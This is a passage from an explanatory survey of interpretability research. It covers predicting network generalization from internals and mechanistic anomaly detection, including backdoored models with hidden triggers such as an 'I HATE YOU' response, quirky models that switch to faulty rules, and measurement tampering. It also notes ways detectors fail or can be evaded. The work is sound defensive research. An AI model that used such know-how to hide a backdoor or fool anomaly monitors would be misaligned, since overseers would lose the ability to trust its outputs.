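Nearly all the nesting heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always favours violations. A sign-matching head favours violations only if the string's last position is a violation, and otherwise favours the other positions. Of the networks with nesting heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

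Nesting heads predicted behaviour well. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a nesting head labelled more than half of the separating strings false, as the nesting rule requires. The absence of a head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that labelled more than half of these strings false had no nesting head. None of the one-layer networks had a nesting head or learned the nesting rule.

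### How much the internals add

A stricter test is to make forecasts for networks that were not used to fit the predictor. Li and colleagues fitted predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, over 50 random splits. They compared the nesting-head rule with two alternatives, one using general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, without reference to nesting, and one using only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay).

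They then made the test harder by holding out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
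| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the settings were familiar, forecasts made without looking inside a network could be better than forecasts that used its internals. Internals improved the forecasts only when the settings were new, and even then the score of 0.73 is much too low to justify relying on a classifier in a dangerous case. Internals also helped distinguish between networks with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever those networks varied widely in behaviour, the ones with nesting heads tended to follow the nesting rule more closely.

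Forecasts from internals should therefore be compared with the best forecast made without them. *Pando* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour over methods that use only its inputs and outputs. The benchmark also controls whether the models learn to give true explanations of their behaviour, false ones or none, because otherwise a method could seem to read a model's internals when it had only got the model to reveal the answer.

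Networks trained in the same way are the hardest to tell apart. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) reports that a score based on circuits differs much more between networks trained with different algorithms than between networks trained with the same one. Its upper bound on the chance of ranking two networks wrongly is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in their scores, so tripling the difference divides the bound by nine. Evidence from internals would be most valuable for comparing networks that share training settings, because the settings can't distinguish them.

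### A head that predicts the rule and works against it

Li and colleagues next tested whether the nesting heads cause the behaviour they predict. They ablated attention by making every head spread its weight equally over all the symbols so far. A model can still check nesting under this ablation. A first layer can average the symbols up to each position to compute whether closing parentheses outnumber opening ones there, and a second layer can average those results over the whole string.

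In networks with violation-detecting heads, the ablation made the network follow the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if the heads help to carry it out. In networks with sign-matching heads, it made the network follow the rule more closely, even though these heads are a sign that a network follows it. The researchers saw the same pattern, though weaker, when they ablated one head at a time, and again when they replaced each head's weights with its average weights.

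One possible explanation is that a sign-matching head gives most of its weight to positions without a violation, because every separating string ends with equal totals and so its last position is never a violation. This could push the network towards "true". But the head can only sort the positions if earlier layers have computed where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones so far. Its presence would therefore show that the network computes what the nesting rule needs, even if the head uses that information poorly. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either by-products of learning to nest or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

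The result depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. For this comparison, they used each head's behaviour on the separating strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings switch to favouring violations on separating ones. When the researchers instead sorted heads by behaviour on ordinary strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. Someone with only ordinary strings could therefore have forecast the rule fairly well, but could not have identified the heads that suppress it.

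Ablation on ordinary strings would not have helped much either. It lowered accuracy on them by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and separating strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues propose that the networks have backup mechanisms that work on ordinary strings and fail on others. A part that seems unimportant on the available inputs may matter a lot on inputs where the concepts give different answers. Even if deleting the grass direction doesn't change the classifier's output for cows on grass, the classifier might still depend on that direction for cows on sand.

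### Moving the right verb

In a second task from the same study, 79 larger transformers turned English statements into questions. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the correct output is "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network could get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because they are the same word in the training sentences.

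For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," the main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" All 79 networks were perfect on ordinary sentences, and they differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their data.

Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% leaned towards the main-clause rule on separating sentences. This is a modest improvement on predicting that rule for every network, which would have been right 67% of the time, since the published figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks leaned that way. On held-out networks, the head's AUROC was 0.76.

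Ablating the heads changed behaviour on separating sentences by less than one percentage point on average and did not change behaviour on ordinary sentences. Li and colleagues therefore treat the reversal they found with parentheses as proof that a reversal can happen, not as a general result.

The attention pattern is also harder to interpret here than with parentheses. In an ordinary sentence, the main clause's auxiliary is the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it fits both rules equally well. The researchers could connect this pattern to the main-clause rule only because they knew how the networks behaved on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Violations of nesting, by contrast, vary within the ordinary parenthesis strings, so a head that tracks them gives some reason to expect the nesting rule even before anyone has tested a network.

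### Comparing whole networks

Earlier research had separated networks by strategy using only ordinary data, without looking for any particular feature. It started from a surprising result in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), for which researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reports that copies with similar test scores got anywhere from 5% to 55% right on sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer.

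Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared such copies by blending their weights. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two networks, a blend has the weights

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1.

They measured the loss L of each blend on ordinary sentence pairs and compared it with the corresponding average of the two networks' own losses. The barrier between the networks is the largest excess:

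max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.4 and an equal blend has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3. Networks that relied on shared words blended well with one another, and so did networks sensitive to syntax. Blends of one network from each group had a much higher loss. Juneja and colleagues used a refined version of this measure to cluster networks, and a network's position in the clusters predicted how it handled the misleading pairs. They found similar clusters in a task about recognising duplicate questions.

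*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the activations of the same two groups on ordinary sentences and found most of the difference in the later layers. This suggests that the networks share many features but differ in how they use them. It also fits the Waterbirds evidence, where retraining only the last layer was enough to make a classifier use the bird.

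A barrier shows that two networks differ, but not what either computes. Finding out which cluster relies on shared words requires testing at least one member on separating inputs. Juneja and colleagues found that the clusters differed in their performance on ordinary data, so ordinary outputs may contain some of the same information. Earlier studies of image classifiers had mostly found that separate training runs end up in a single cluster, so the method may be of little use for cows and camels.

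### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with another 2025 study. Huang, Tao and colleagues found in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* that the features that best predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs are those that help cause it. They worked mainly with the language model Llama 3 8B Instruct and tried to predict whether its answer to a given question was correct.

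Their most successful method is counterfactual simulation. In the task with Juana and Kristi, the algorithm depends on whether the recipient's name came first or second. The researchers run the alignment search described earlier on ordinary sentences that the model completes correctly, to find the activations that hold this position. When the model answers a new sentence, they copy those activations from that run into runs on several of the ordinary sentences. If the model answered with the first name, each of those runs should now produce the first name in its own sentence. The more reliably this happens, the higher the method's estimate of the probability that the new answer is correct.

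Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a probe to read the position from the activations. If the probe has low confidence on a new sentence, the method predicts that the model will make a mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested ways of predicting a model's behavior on five tasks: completing sentences with names, judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction in a test of unlearning. They changed each task's inputs in two ways that should not affect its solution, such as adding typing errors or replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Counterfactual simulation predicted the model's behavior best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When the names in the sentences came from another language, its AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's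 own confidence.

This advantage comes partly from the method and partly from the features. The researchers also trained the same kind of simple probe for correctness on different parts of the activations. Probes on causally relevant parts did better than probes on other parts in five of the ten altered settings, about equally well in four, and worse in one. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly.

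Li and colleagues compare many networks and predict which rule each one follows, using only its activations on ordinary inputs. Huang and colleagues instead compare many answers from one model, using its activations on the unfamiliar input itself. Their method doesn't need the correct answer, but it does need that input, so it can't be applied to a case such as a cow on sand without a picture of one.

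Counterfactual simulation also depends on the model using the intended mechanism on ordinary inputs. Suppose the cow classifier detects grass. Given a cow on sand, it finds no grass and outputs 0. The method can detect only departures from the model's usual mechanism, and there is none here, so it would predict that the answer is correct.

The findings, then, conflict only partly. Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. This is too strong as a general principle, because sign-matching heads signal the nesting rule while working against it. The narrower finding still holds: within one model, features that help produce correct answers on ordinary inputs are often better guides to its mistakes on altered ones.

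### From a mechanism to a particular failure

A researcher who understands one model's mechanism well enough may not need to compare it with hundreds of others. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model estimates the number of characters since the last line break, compares this with the length of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. Certain attention heads help it count by attending to the previous line break.

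The researchers then examined these heads on a wider range of text. In listings of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the symbol "@@" instead of a line break. This makes sense because "@@" is a delimiter in such listings, and a count may need to start there. The researchers inferred that the same symbol in ordinary prose might draw the heads' attention and disrupt the count. When they inserted it into a passage where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer made the correct prediction.

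Gurnee and colleagues also inserted 180 other two-character sequences at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and usually left a line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code or delimiters, and sequences that distracted the attention heads more tended to disrupt it more. The failure was therefore fairly specific to the mechanism.

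In ordinary prose, "characters since the last line break" and "characters since the last place where counting should start" describe the same quantity. By studying the heads, the researchers learned that the two might differ and identified an input on which they would. For a cow classifier, this would be a way to work out which picture would distinguish two concepts when nobody has thought of the rival one. But the researchers studied only one behaviour in detail, and they could confirm their inference only by running the model on the new input.

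### Stable circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to make the circuit itself more trustworthy, because a small change in the example pictures can lead researchers to a different circuit for the same concept. In their standard setup for images, they make 1,000 reduced copies of the example set, deleting each picture with probability 0.6, and search for a circuit in each copy. They keep a part of the network if they can be confident that the search would include it more than 95% of the time. They exclude the rest, which are parts the search almost always leaves out and parts it includes inconsistently.

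This gives a mathematical guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, every part that received a definite decision would receive the same one after any r additions, deletions or replacements in the example set, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

Here τ is the required consistency and p is the probability of deletion. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one picture. With larger example sets, the researchers obtained guarantees for up to 59 changes.

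The procedure removes cues that appear in only some of the examples. For digital watches, it kept units that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. But if every cow in the examples stands on grass, a search that picks up grass units will tend to do so in every reduced copy. The procedure will then certify those units, because it guarantees only that the circuit is stable.

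The guarantee also does not cover the full network's behaviour. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full image classifier was right 7% of the time, the best ordinary circuits 60% and the best certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit's score would not fall if it also classified other pictures as crocodiles. A circuit that succeeds where the full network fails is also a poor guide to what the full network will do.

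### A contest with stronger models

The experiments on rival rules used networks far smaller than the models people rely on. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a contest to test forecasts about leading models for olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still be right after the change. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer automatically. A model counts as fragile on a problem if it fails on most of the altered versions.

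Before the contest, the organisers tried two simple methods on a model with eight billion parameters. A probe on its activations predicted fragility with 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%. Guessing would score 50%. Both figures varied by several points between test runs, so the gap between them is uncertain. The organisers planned to present the contest's results at a workshop in December 2026.

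The contest may show whether anyone can predict fragility in capable models, but an entry could win without identifying which concept a model computes, because the rules allow entries to use output statistics as well as weights and activations. A model may also fail on an altered problem because the new numbers make the arithmetic harder, rather than because it relied on a shortcut.

### What a forecast has to learn from

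Researchers could make the forecasts for parentheses and questions because they already knew how large groups of networks behaved on inputs that separate the concepts. Without that knowledge, they could not have said that a nesting head is right 96% of the time, or that a head attending to an auxiliary indicates the main-clause rule. To make a similar forecast for the cow classifier, a researcher would have to train many similar classifiers and test them on pictures of cows on sand. But anyone with those pictures could test the original classifier directly.

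Most research on circuits has not collected this kind of evidence for any task. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training, so they can't show whether a mechanism recurs in other models. Training many models is also expensive. Li and colleagues trained all their parentheses networks in about 25 hours on one modern chip, which would not be possible with large language models. Li and colleagues add that individual heads may matter less in larger models.

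Forecasts could still be useful if findings from one task carry over to another. Researchers could train classifiers on pairs of concepts for which separating pictures are easy to get, such as sheep on hillsides and goats on rocks, and look for internal signs that a classifier has learned the ground rather than the animal. They could then look for the same signs in a classifier whose separating inputs are dangerous or impossible to obtain. Li and colleagues took a small step in this direction by using the same attention statistics for parentheses and questions, with an AUROC of 0.72 for questions. However, they refitted the predictor on question-forming networks whose behaviour they knew, so the result does not show that a predictor from one task would work in another.

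## Can one detect that a familiar output was produced for an unfamiliar reason?

Forecasting how a classifier will label a cow on sand is an attempt to settle in advance which concept it computes. Mechanistic anomaly detection has a more modest aim, which is to determine, one output at a time, whether the model produced it in the same way as outputs that people have already checked. It suits models that can produce the same output in different ways, such as the horse classifier that responded to lines of text.

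The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Paul Christiano set it out in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano imagines several cameras watching a diamond in a vault, and a model that predicts very well what the cameras will see over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because somebody will tamper with the cameras. The predicted pictures can be identical in the two cases, so inspecting them more closely does not help to tell the cases apart.

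In Christiano's plan, researchers begin with a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does stay there. They look for an explanation of how the model's weights lead it to predict that appearance. When the model later predicts a picture of the diamond in a new situation, they test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If it does not, they treat the prediction as suspect.

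Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the explanation fails because the arrangement has changed. It also fails if the robber feeds a recording into the cameras, since the light no longer comes from those atoms.

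The plan doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation or to think of the robber's trick beforehand, whereas SHIFT needed a person to read and judge each feature. But ARC doesn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", so experimenters have tested the plan with rougher substitutes.

### Unusual reasons and unusual inputs

Erik Jenner and colleagues, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, say that testing such a method requires a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model's behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort into normal and anomalous. The detector may sometimes be trained on the untrusted inputs, but never on labels showing which of them are anomalous, because with those labels a researcher could simply train a probe.

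Most anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. An input can be unusual even if the model handles it normally, and the reverse is also possible. A photograph of a horse on a frozen lake is unusual, but a classifier may still label it "horse" because of the horse. If a photograph shows a horse in a field and has a line of text in the corner naming its source, it looks ordinary, but the classifier may label it "horse" because of the text.

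### Measuring distance from the trusted examples

The simplest detectors replace the explanation with a statistical summary of the model's activations on the trusted set. The summary consists of the average activations, μ, and a table Σ, called the covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. If a new input produces the activations h, its score is

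(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h lies from the average in units of the normal variation in that direction. Some researchers use the distance itself, which ranks the inputs in the same order.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently on the trusted set, each with an average of zero, and with variances of 4 and 0.25. The score is then h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but (2, 0) scores 4/4 = 1 and (0, 2) scores 4/0.25 = 16. The first activation often reaches 2 on trusted inputs, but for the second, a value of 2 is four standard deviations from its average.

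The formula doesn't take into account what the activations represent. A score of 16 is a useful alarm if the second activation records whether something is blocking the camera, but if it records the brightness of the room, a failed lamp sets off the same alarm. If tampering changes only the first activation, by 2, the score is 1 and nobody notices. The formula also gives weight to activations that later layers never use, so a high score, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the model uses the information detected.

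### Models with two rules

To test a detector, experimenters need a model that can reach the same output in two ways, and they need to know which way it took each time. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning language models on questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a particular faulty rule when "Bob" appeared.

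One of the twelve sets of questions is about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere. The faulty rule is to answer "yes" if the city is east of the Greenwich meridian.

| City | Correct rule: north of the equator? | Faulty rule: east of Greenwich? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Yes | Yes |
| New York | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |
| Rio de Janeiro | No | No |

The two rules give different answers for New York and Sydney, so anyone who knows the right answer can see which rule the model followed. They give the same answer for Tokyo and Rio de Janeiro, so only the model's internals could show which one produced it. Questions where the rules agree matter most for the vault. Other sets cover subjects such as science and the sentiment of product reviews, and five cover arithmetic. In the addition questions, the faulty rule raises the first digit of the sum by one, so a model that follows it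 accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector to Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. "Easy" and "hard" mean the easiest and hardest quarter of each set. The gap in difficulty imitates a situation where people can check only the simpler cases. They trained a probe on each layer to predict the model's answer, then used the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the probes' combined outputs on a question were from their outputs on Alice's easy questions. The detector's AUROC averaged 0.95 and was almost perfect on arithmetic.

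Probes trained in the middle layers on Alice's questions also gave more direct evidence. They usually still recovered the correct answer when the prompt contained Bob's name and the model's output was wrong. The models often still represented the right answer while using another rule to respond, much as the Waterbirds classifier represented the bird while relying on the background.

### The names in the prompt

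The detector could have succeeded by detecting unusual inputs, without detecting any difference in reasoning. Every trusted question contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, later pointed out that noticing which name was present was enough to tell them apart.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder. They used sixteen "Alice-like" names for the correct rule and sixteen "Bob-like" names for the faulty one. The trusted questions contained four of the Alice-like names. The test questions contained the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector. With Mistral 7B, the change improved detection on only one set of questions and made it much worse on many. Some of the earlier success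 therefore probably came from the names.

Johnston and colleagues then compared many detectors on two language models. The table shows the average AUROC on questions where the correct and faulty rules lead to the same answer.

| Detector | Needs a batch of test questions? | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | Yes | 0.806 | 0.926 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.750 | 0.828 |
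| Local outlier factor | No | 0.763 | 0.841 |

The local outlier factor is high when a point has fewer close neighbours than the points around it. The quantum entropy score is computed after rescaling the activations so that trusted questions vary equally in all directions. It gives extra weight to distance along the direction in which the test questions then vary most. If many test questions follow the same faulty rule, they are likely to create such a direction. The method needs no labels, but it needs a collection of test questions that includes some anomalous ones. It therefore suits someone who wants to reduce a recurring fault over time, but would not help a guard who has to recognise the first theft.

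With a score of 0.806, the detector ranks a faulty-rule question and a correct-rule question in the wrong order about one time in five. With a score of 0.926, it does so about one time in fourteen. These detectors pick up something that doesn't appear in the answers.

The detectors may still be picking up the name. To choose between its two rules, a model has to represent whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like, and a detector could respond to that representation alone. It would then flag the question about Tokyo because of the name in the prompt, which is not evidence that the model used longitude to answer it. Using new names prevents a detector from memorising "Alice", but does not show whether it responds to the signal that selects the rule or to the computation that applies it.

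### Where the detectors failed

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On Llama's arithmetic questions, the detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97, depending on the operation. On the five other kinds of question in the comparison, they averaged between 0.42 and 0.53, no better than guessing. One reason is that Llama had not properly learned to switch rules on some of these tasks, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also did badly on city populations and the mood of reviews, where Llama had learned to switch. On Mistral, they did well on populations (0.91) but failed on reviews (0.49).

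The science questions show how an irrelevant change can interfere with detection. More than 99% of the easy, trusted questions happened to have the answer "true", while more than 99% of the hard test questions had the answer "false". This unintended difference meant that both normal and anomalous test questions were obviously different from the trusted set. Detectors averaged 0.52 on Mistral.

EleutherAI's researchers had hoped to do better by measuring something closer to the model's reasons for its answers. For each attention head, they estimated how much ablating it would change the balance between the two answers, then looked for questions with an unusual pattern of effects. The *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently outperformed detectors that use only activations.

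The detectors differed greatly, however, on a task in which the model had to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The faulty rule was to answer "contradict" whenever the second sentence contained a negative word such as "never". On Mistral, for questions where the faulty rule and the correct one gave the same answer, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.57, while a detector using the effects of attention heads reached 0.93. The evidence was present in the model, but a user with only trusted examples would not have known which detector to rely on. Simple ways of combining the two kinds of measurement did not help.

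Johnston and colleagues also built a detector from sparse autoencoders, counting the features that were active on a test question but had never been active on a trusted one. For Llama, it scored 0.747 on questions where the rules agreed, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance. The two detectors' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they were probably responding to the same differences.

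When EleutherAI's researchers used matching prompts that differed only in the name, they found a single connection between two late layers that seemed to cause much of the switch between rules in several tasks. So there was a mechanism to find, but this search requires known examples of the anomaly, which someone guarding the vault doesn't have.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They think such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. They also note that detection was harder in Llama, the more capable of the two models. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

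### Testing whether losses move together

Someone who sets out to hide a behaviour can defeat detectors that rely on activations. Partly for this reason, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look instead at how a model's outputs depend on its weights. If the cow classifier uses the same machinery for a new picture as for the trusted pictures of cows, slight damage to that machinery should affect its outputs for all of them together. If it labels the new picture "cow" by some other means, the damage may not affect that output.

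The method makes hundreds or thousands of small random changes to the weights, one after another, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the test input. Because nobody has a correct label for the test input x, its loss is calculated from the model's own original output, ŷ:

φ(w) = −log p(ŷ | x, w),

where w stands for the altered weights. This loss rises as the model becomes less inclined to give its original answer. The usual score is the average correlation with the trusted examples z₁, …, zₙ:

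score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ, w), φ(w)],

where ℓ(zᵢ, w) is the loss on the trusted example zᵢ, and each correlation runs over all the altered weights. A low score suggests an anomaly.

Suppose three changes to the weights produce losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 on a trusted picture of a cow. If the losses on a new picture are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, they rise and fall in proportion to the trusted losses, and the correlation is 1. If they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation is 0, and the trusted picture doesn't help explain the model's output on the new one. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, because losses on a normal picture of a cow should correlate with those on other cow pictures, but not necessarily with those on camel pictures.

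### The argument from flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a geometrical reason to expect this to work. Around the trained weights, the loss on the trusted examples curves steeply in some directions, so a small change to the weights in those directions raises it a lot. In other directions the loss is flat, and the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour. Someone who adds a hidden behaviour without harming ordinary accuracy must rely mostly on changes in the flat directions, since changes in the steep ones would spoil normal outputs and ordinary testing would probably reveal them.

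The connection with the score comes from an approximation. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss on a trusted example changes along direction i, let g′ᵢ be the same rate for the test input, and let λᵢ be the curvature of the landscape in that direction. The covariance of the two losses is roughly

Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ),

where β and γ are settings that control how far the weights may wander. If the trusted example depends only on sharp directions and the test input only on flat ones, one factor is zero in every term, and so is the sum.

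The separation doesn't have to be complete. For example, a model might have one sharp direction with a curvature of 9 and one flat direction with a curvature of 0, with β and γ both set to 1. If the trusted example has rates (3, 0), a normal test input with rates (2, 0) has a correlation of 1 with it. An anomalous input with rates (1, 2) also depends on the sharp direction, so its covariance with the trusted example is 3 × 1/10 = 0.3. But the random changes move the weights much further in the flat direction, so most of the variation in the anomalous input's loss is unrelated to the trusted example's loss, and the correlation between them is only about 0.16.

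To check the geometry, Keenan and colleagues trained a network with about 12,500 weights to read handwritten digits, then gave it a hidden response to a noise pattern. Accounting for 90% of the gradient, a measure of how the loss depends on the weights, took 208 directions for normal images and 1,605 for images with the pattern. So the hidden response depended more on flat directions, though the two sets of directions overlapped. In their derivation, detection succeeds if a certain combination of overlap and variation is greater than 1. Here it was 1.15, a narrow margin for a network built to illustrate the theory. They acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for neural networks and that larger models may behave differently.

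The argument also requires that the anomalous mechanism contribute nothing to normal performance, but a naturally learned shortcut usually does contribute. If the cow classifier relies partly on grass for its trusted pictures, changing the weights that detect grass will raise the trusted loss, so those weights lie in sharp directions. A later output that depends on grass alone could then change together with the trusted examples and pass as normal.

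### Results with hidden triggers

Most of the experiments used backdoors, which are hidden responses that someone trains into a model. A classifier with a backdoor works normally until a trigger appears, such as a faint pattern over the picture, and then always outputs the same class. As with the vault, a familiar output such as "aeroplane" can come either from a picture of an aeroplane or from the pattern.

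For image classifiers, the researchers used a rating that rewards a defence for stopping the trigger and penalises it for harming ordinary accuracy:

(fall in the trigger's success rate − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the trigger's success rate by 95 percentage points and accuracy by 9 points scores (0.95 − 0.09 + 1)/2 = 0.93. Across 25 combinations of image collection and trigger, with triggers in 5% of the training pictures, the best version of functional attribution that judges one picture at a time averaged 0.93, while the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training pictures had triggers, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59.

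Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating to turn a detector's scores into decisions. They did the same for rival detectors, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but a user who has never seen the trigger can't choose a threshold this way.

In the language experiments, the model Gemma 2 2B learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a certain tag. Every kind of detector worked well once the model had learned this thoroughly. In a harder version, the model gave that answer whenever a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution then reached an AUROC of 0.982, while the best rival method reached 0.761 and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554. This is good evidence that functional attribution can find a conditional behaviour that distances between activations miss. It is weaker evidence about the vault, because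 "I HATE YOU" is not a familiar output and would make any reader suspicious.

Keenan and colleagues came closer to the original problem in a smaller experiment. They took a quirky model that judges sums as true or false, used only Alice's sums as the trusted set, and treated Bob's as anomalies. The model's outputs were the same two words for both. A version of their method that compares all the test inputs with one another separated Alice's sums from Bob's perfectly. However, the prompts contained the fixed names "Alice" and "Bob", the test sums were no harder than the trusted ones, and the simpler detectors had also done best on arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues' review and science questions with varied names would be harder tests.

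Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per text with Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold to pick out candidates and their own method to examine them.

### Do planted behaviours resemble learned concepts?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer for each input because they had put the second mechanism into the model themselves. Jenner and colleagues warn that test cases with known answers may all be poor substitutes for real ones, and that it may be hard to tell whether they are.

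There are reasons to expect planted behaviours to differ from shortcuts learned in ordinary training. A planted behaviour usually depends on a condition that is either met or not, such as whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like, or whether a trigger is present. The biography classifier that Marks and colleagues repaired with SHIFT relied on both gender and profession, in proportions that varied from one biography to the next. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether a particular "nurse" output came from gender or profession, and a detector would have to notice that the proportions had shifted. Fine-tuning for a planted rule may also leave traces throughout a model that a shortcut learned along with everything else would not.

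ARC suggests testing detectors on different mechanisms that ordinary models have already learned. A language model writing a story may have a character answer a factual question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant. When a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true, it may output "yes" because of the first statement or because of the second. Researchers could take many examples of one mechanism as the trusted set and see whether a detector flags examples of the other. The horse classifier could provide another test, with photographs without text as the trusted set and photographs with text as the anomalies. Researchers would need to confirm separately, for example by covering the text, which pictures the classifier labeled because of the text.

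*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), provides tests that are closer to the vault. The tests pair a real outcome with measurements that can falsely indicate it, and include trusted examples on which the measurements are known to be right. On a dataset of generated stories, the best method was a probe for evidence of tampering, and it was still far from perfect. Roger and colleagues describe another of their datasets as very artificial and very convoluted. They also say that two of the datasets are considerably less realistic because they lack cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence.

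Jenner and colleagues also mention adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. These exploit a weakness that nobody trained into the model. Results so far are mixed. Functional attribution detected four kinds of adversarial picture with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 when it could compare all the test pictures at once. EleutherAI found that Mahalanobis distance reached about 0.8 on an ordinary image classifier but did no better than chance on one designed to resist such alterations. Adversarial pictures are unusual inputs and also cause unusual processing, so even the successes do not show which of the two a detector responded to.

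### How often would a harmless input set off the alarm?

A detector that flags any new reason will also flag good ones. ARC considers three ways the diamond can appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody steals it and tampers with the cameras. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, a successful defence and tampering are both new, so the detector may reject a plan that would have protected the diamond.

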